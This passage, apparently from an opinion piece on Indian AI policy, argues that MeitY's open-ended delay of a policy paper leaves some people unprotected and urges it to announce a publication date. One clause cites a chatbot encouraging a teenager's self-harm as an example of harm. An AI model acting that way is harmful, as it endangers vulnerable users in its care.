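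Indians still have some protection during the delay. The February deepfake rules still apply, fraud is still a crime, and CERT-In can issue warnings about attacks on payment systems without a new law. The delay most hurts people whom existing rules do little to help, such as a teenager whose chatbot encourages self-harm, or a patient who cannot prove that a foreign developer was careless. Their problems have little to do with encryption, and MeitY can ask the public about them without first understanding the newest models.

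The stated reason could also justify years of delay, because developers release more capable models every few months. MeitY could avoid this by announcing a publication date and saying that a supplement would cover later changes in the technology. Without a date, companies cannot plan their responses, and nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it is rewriting the paper or has put it aside.
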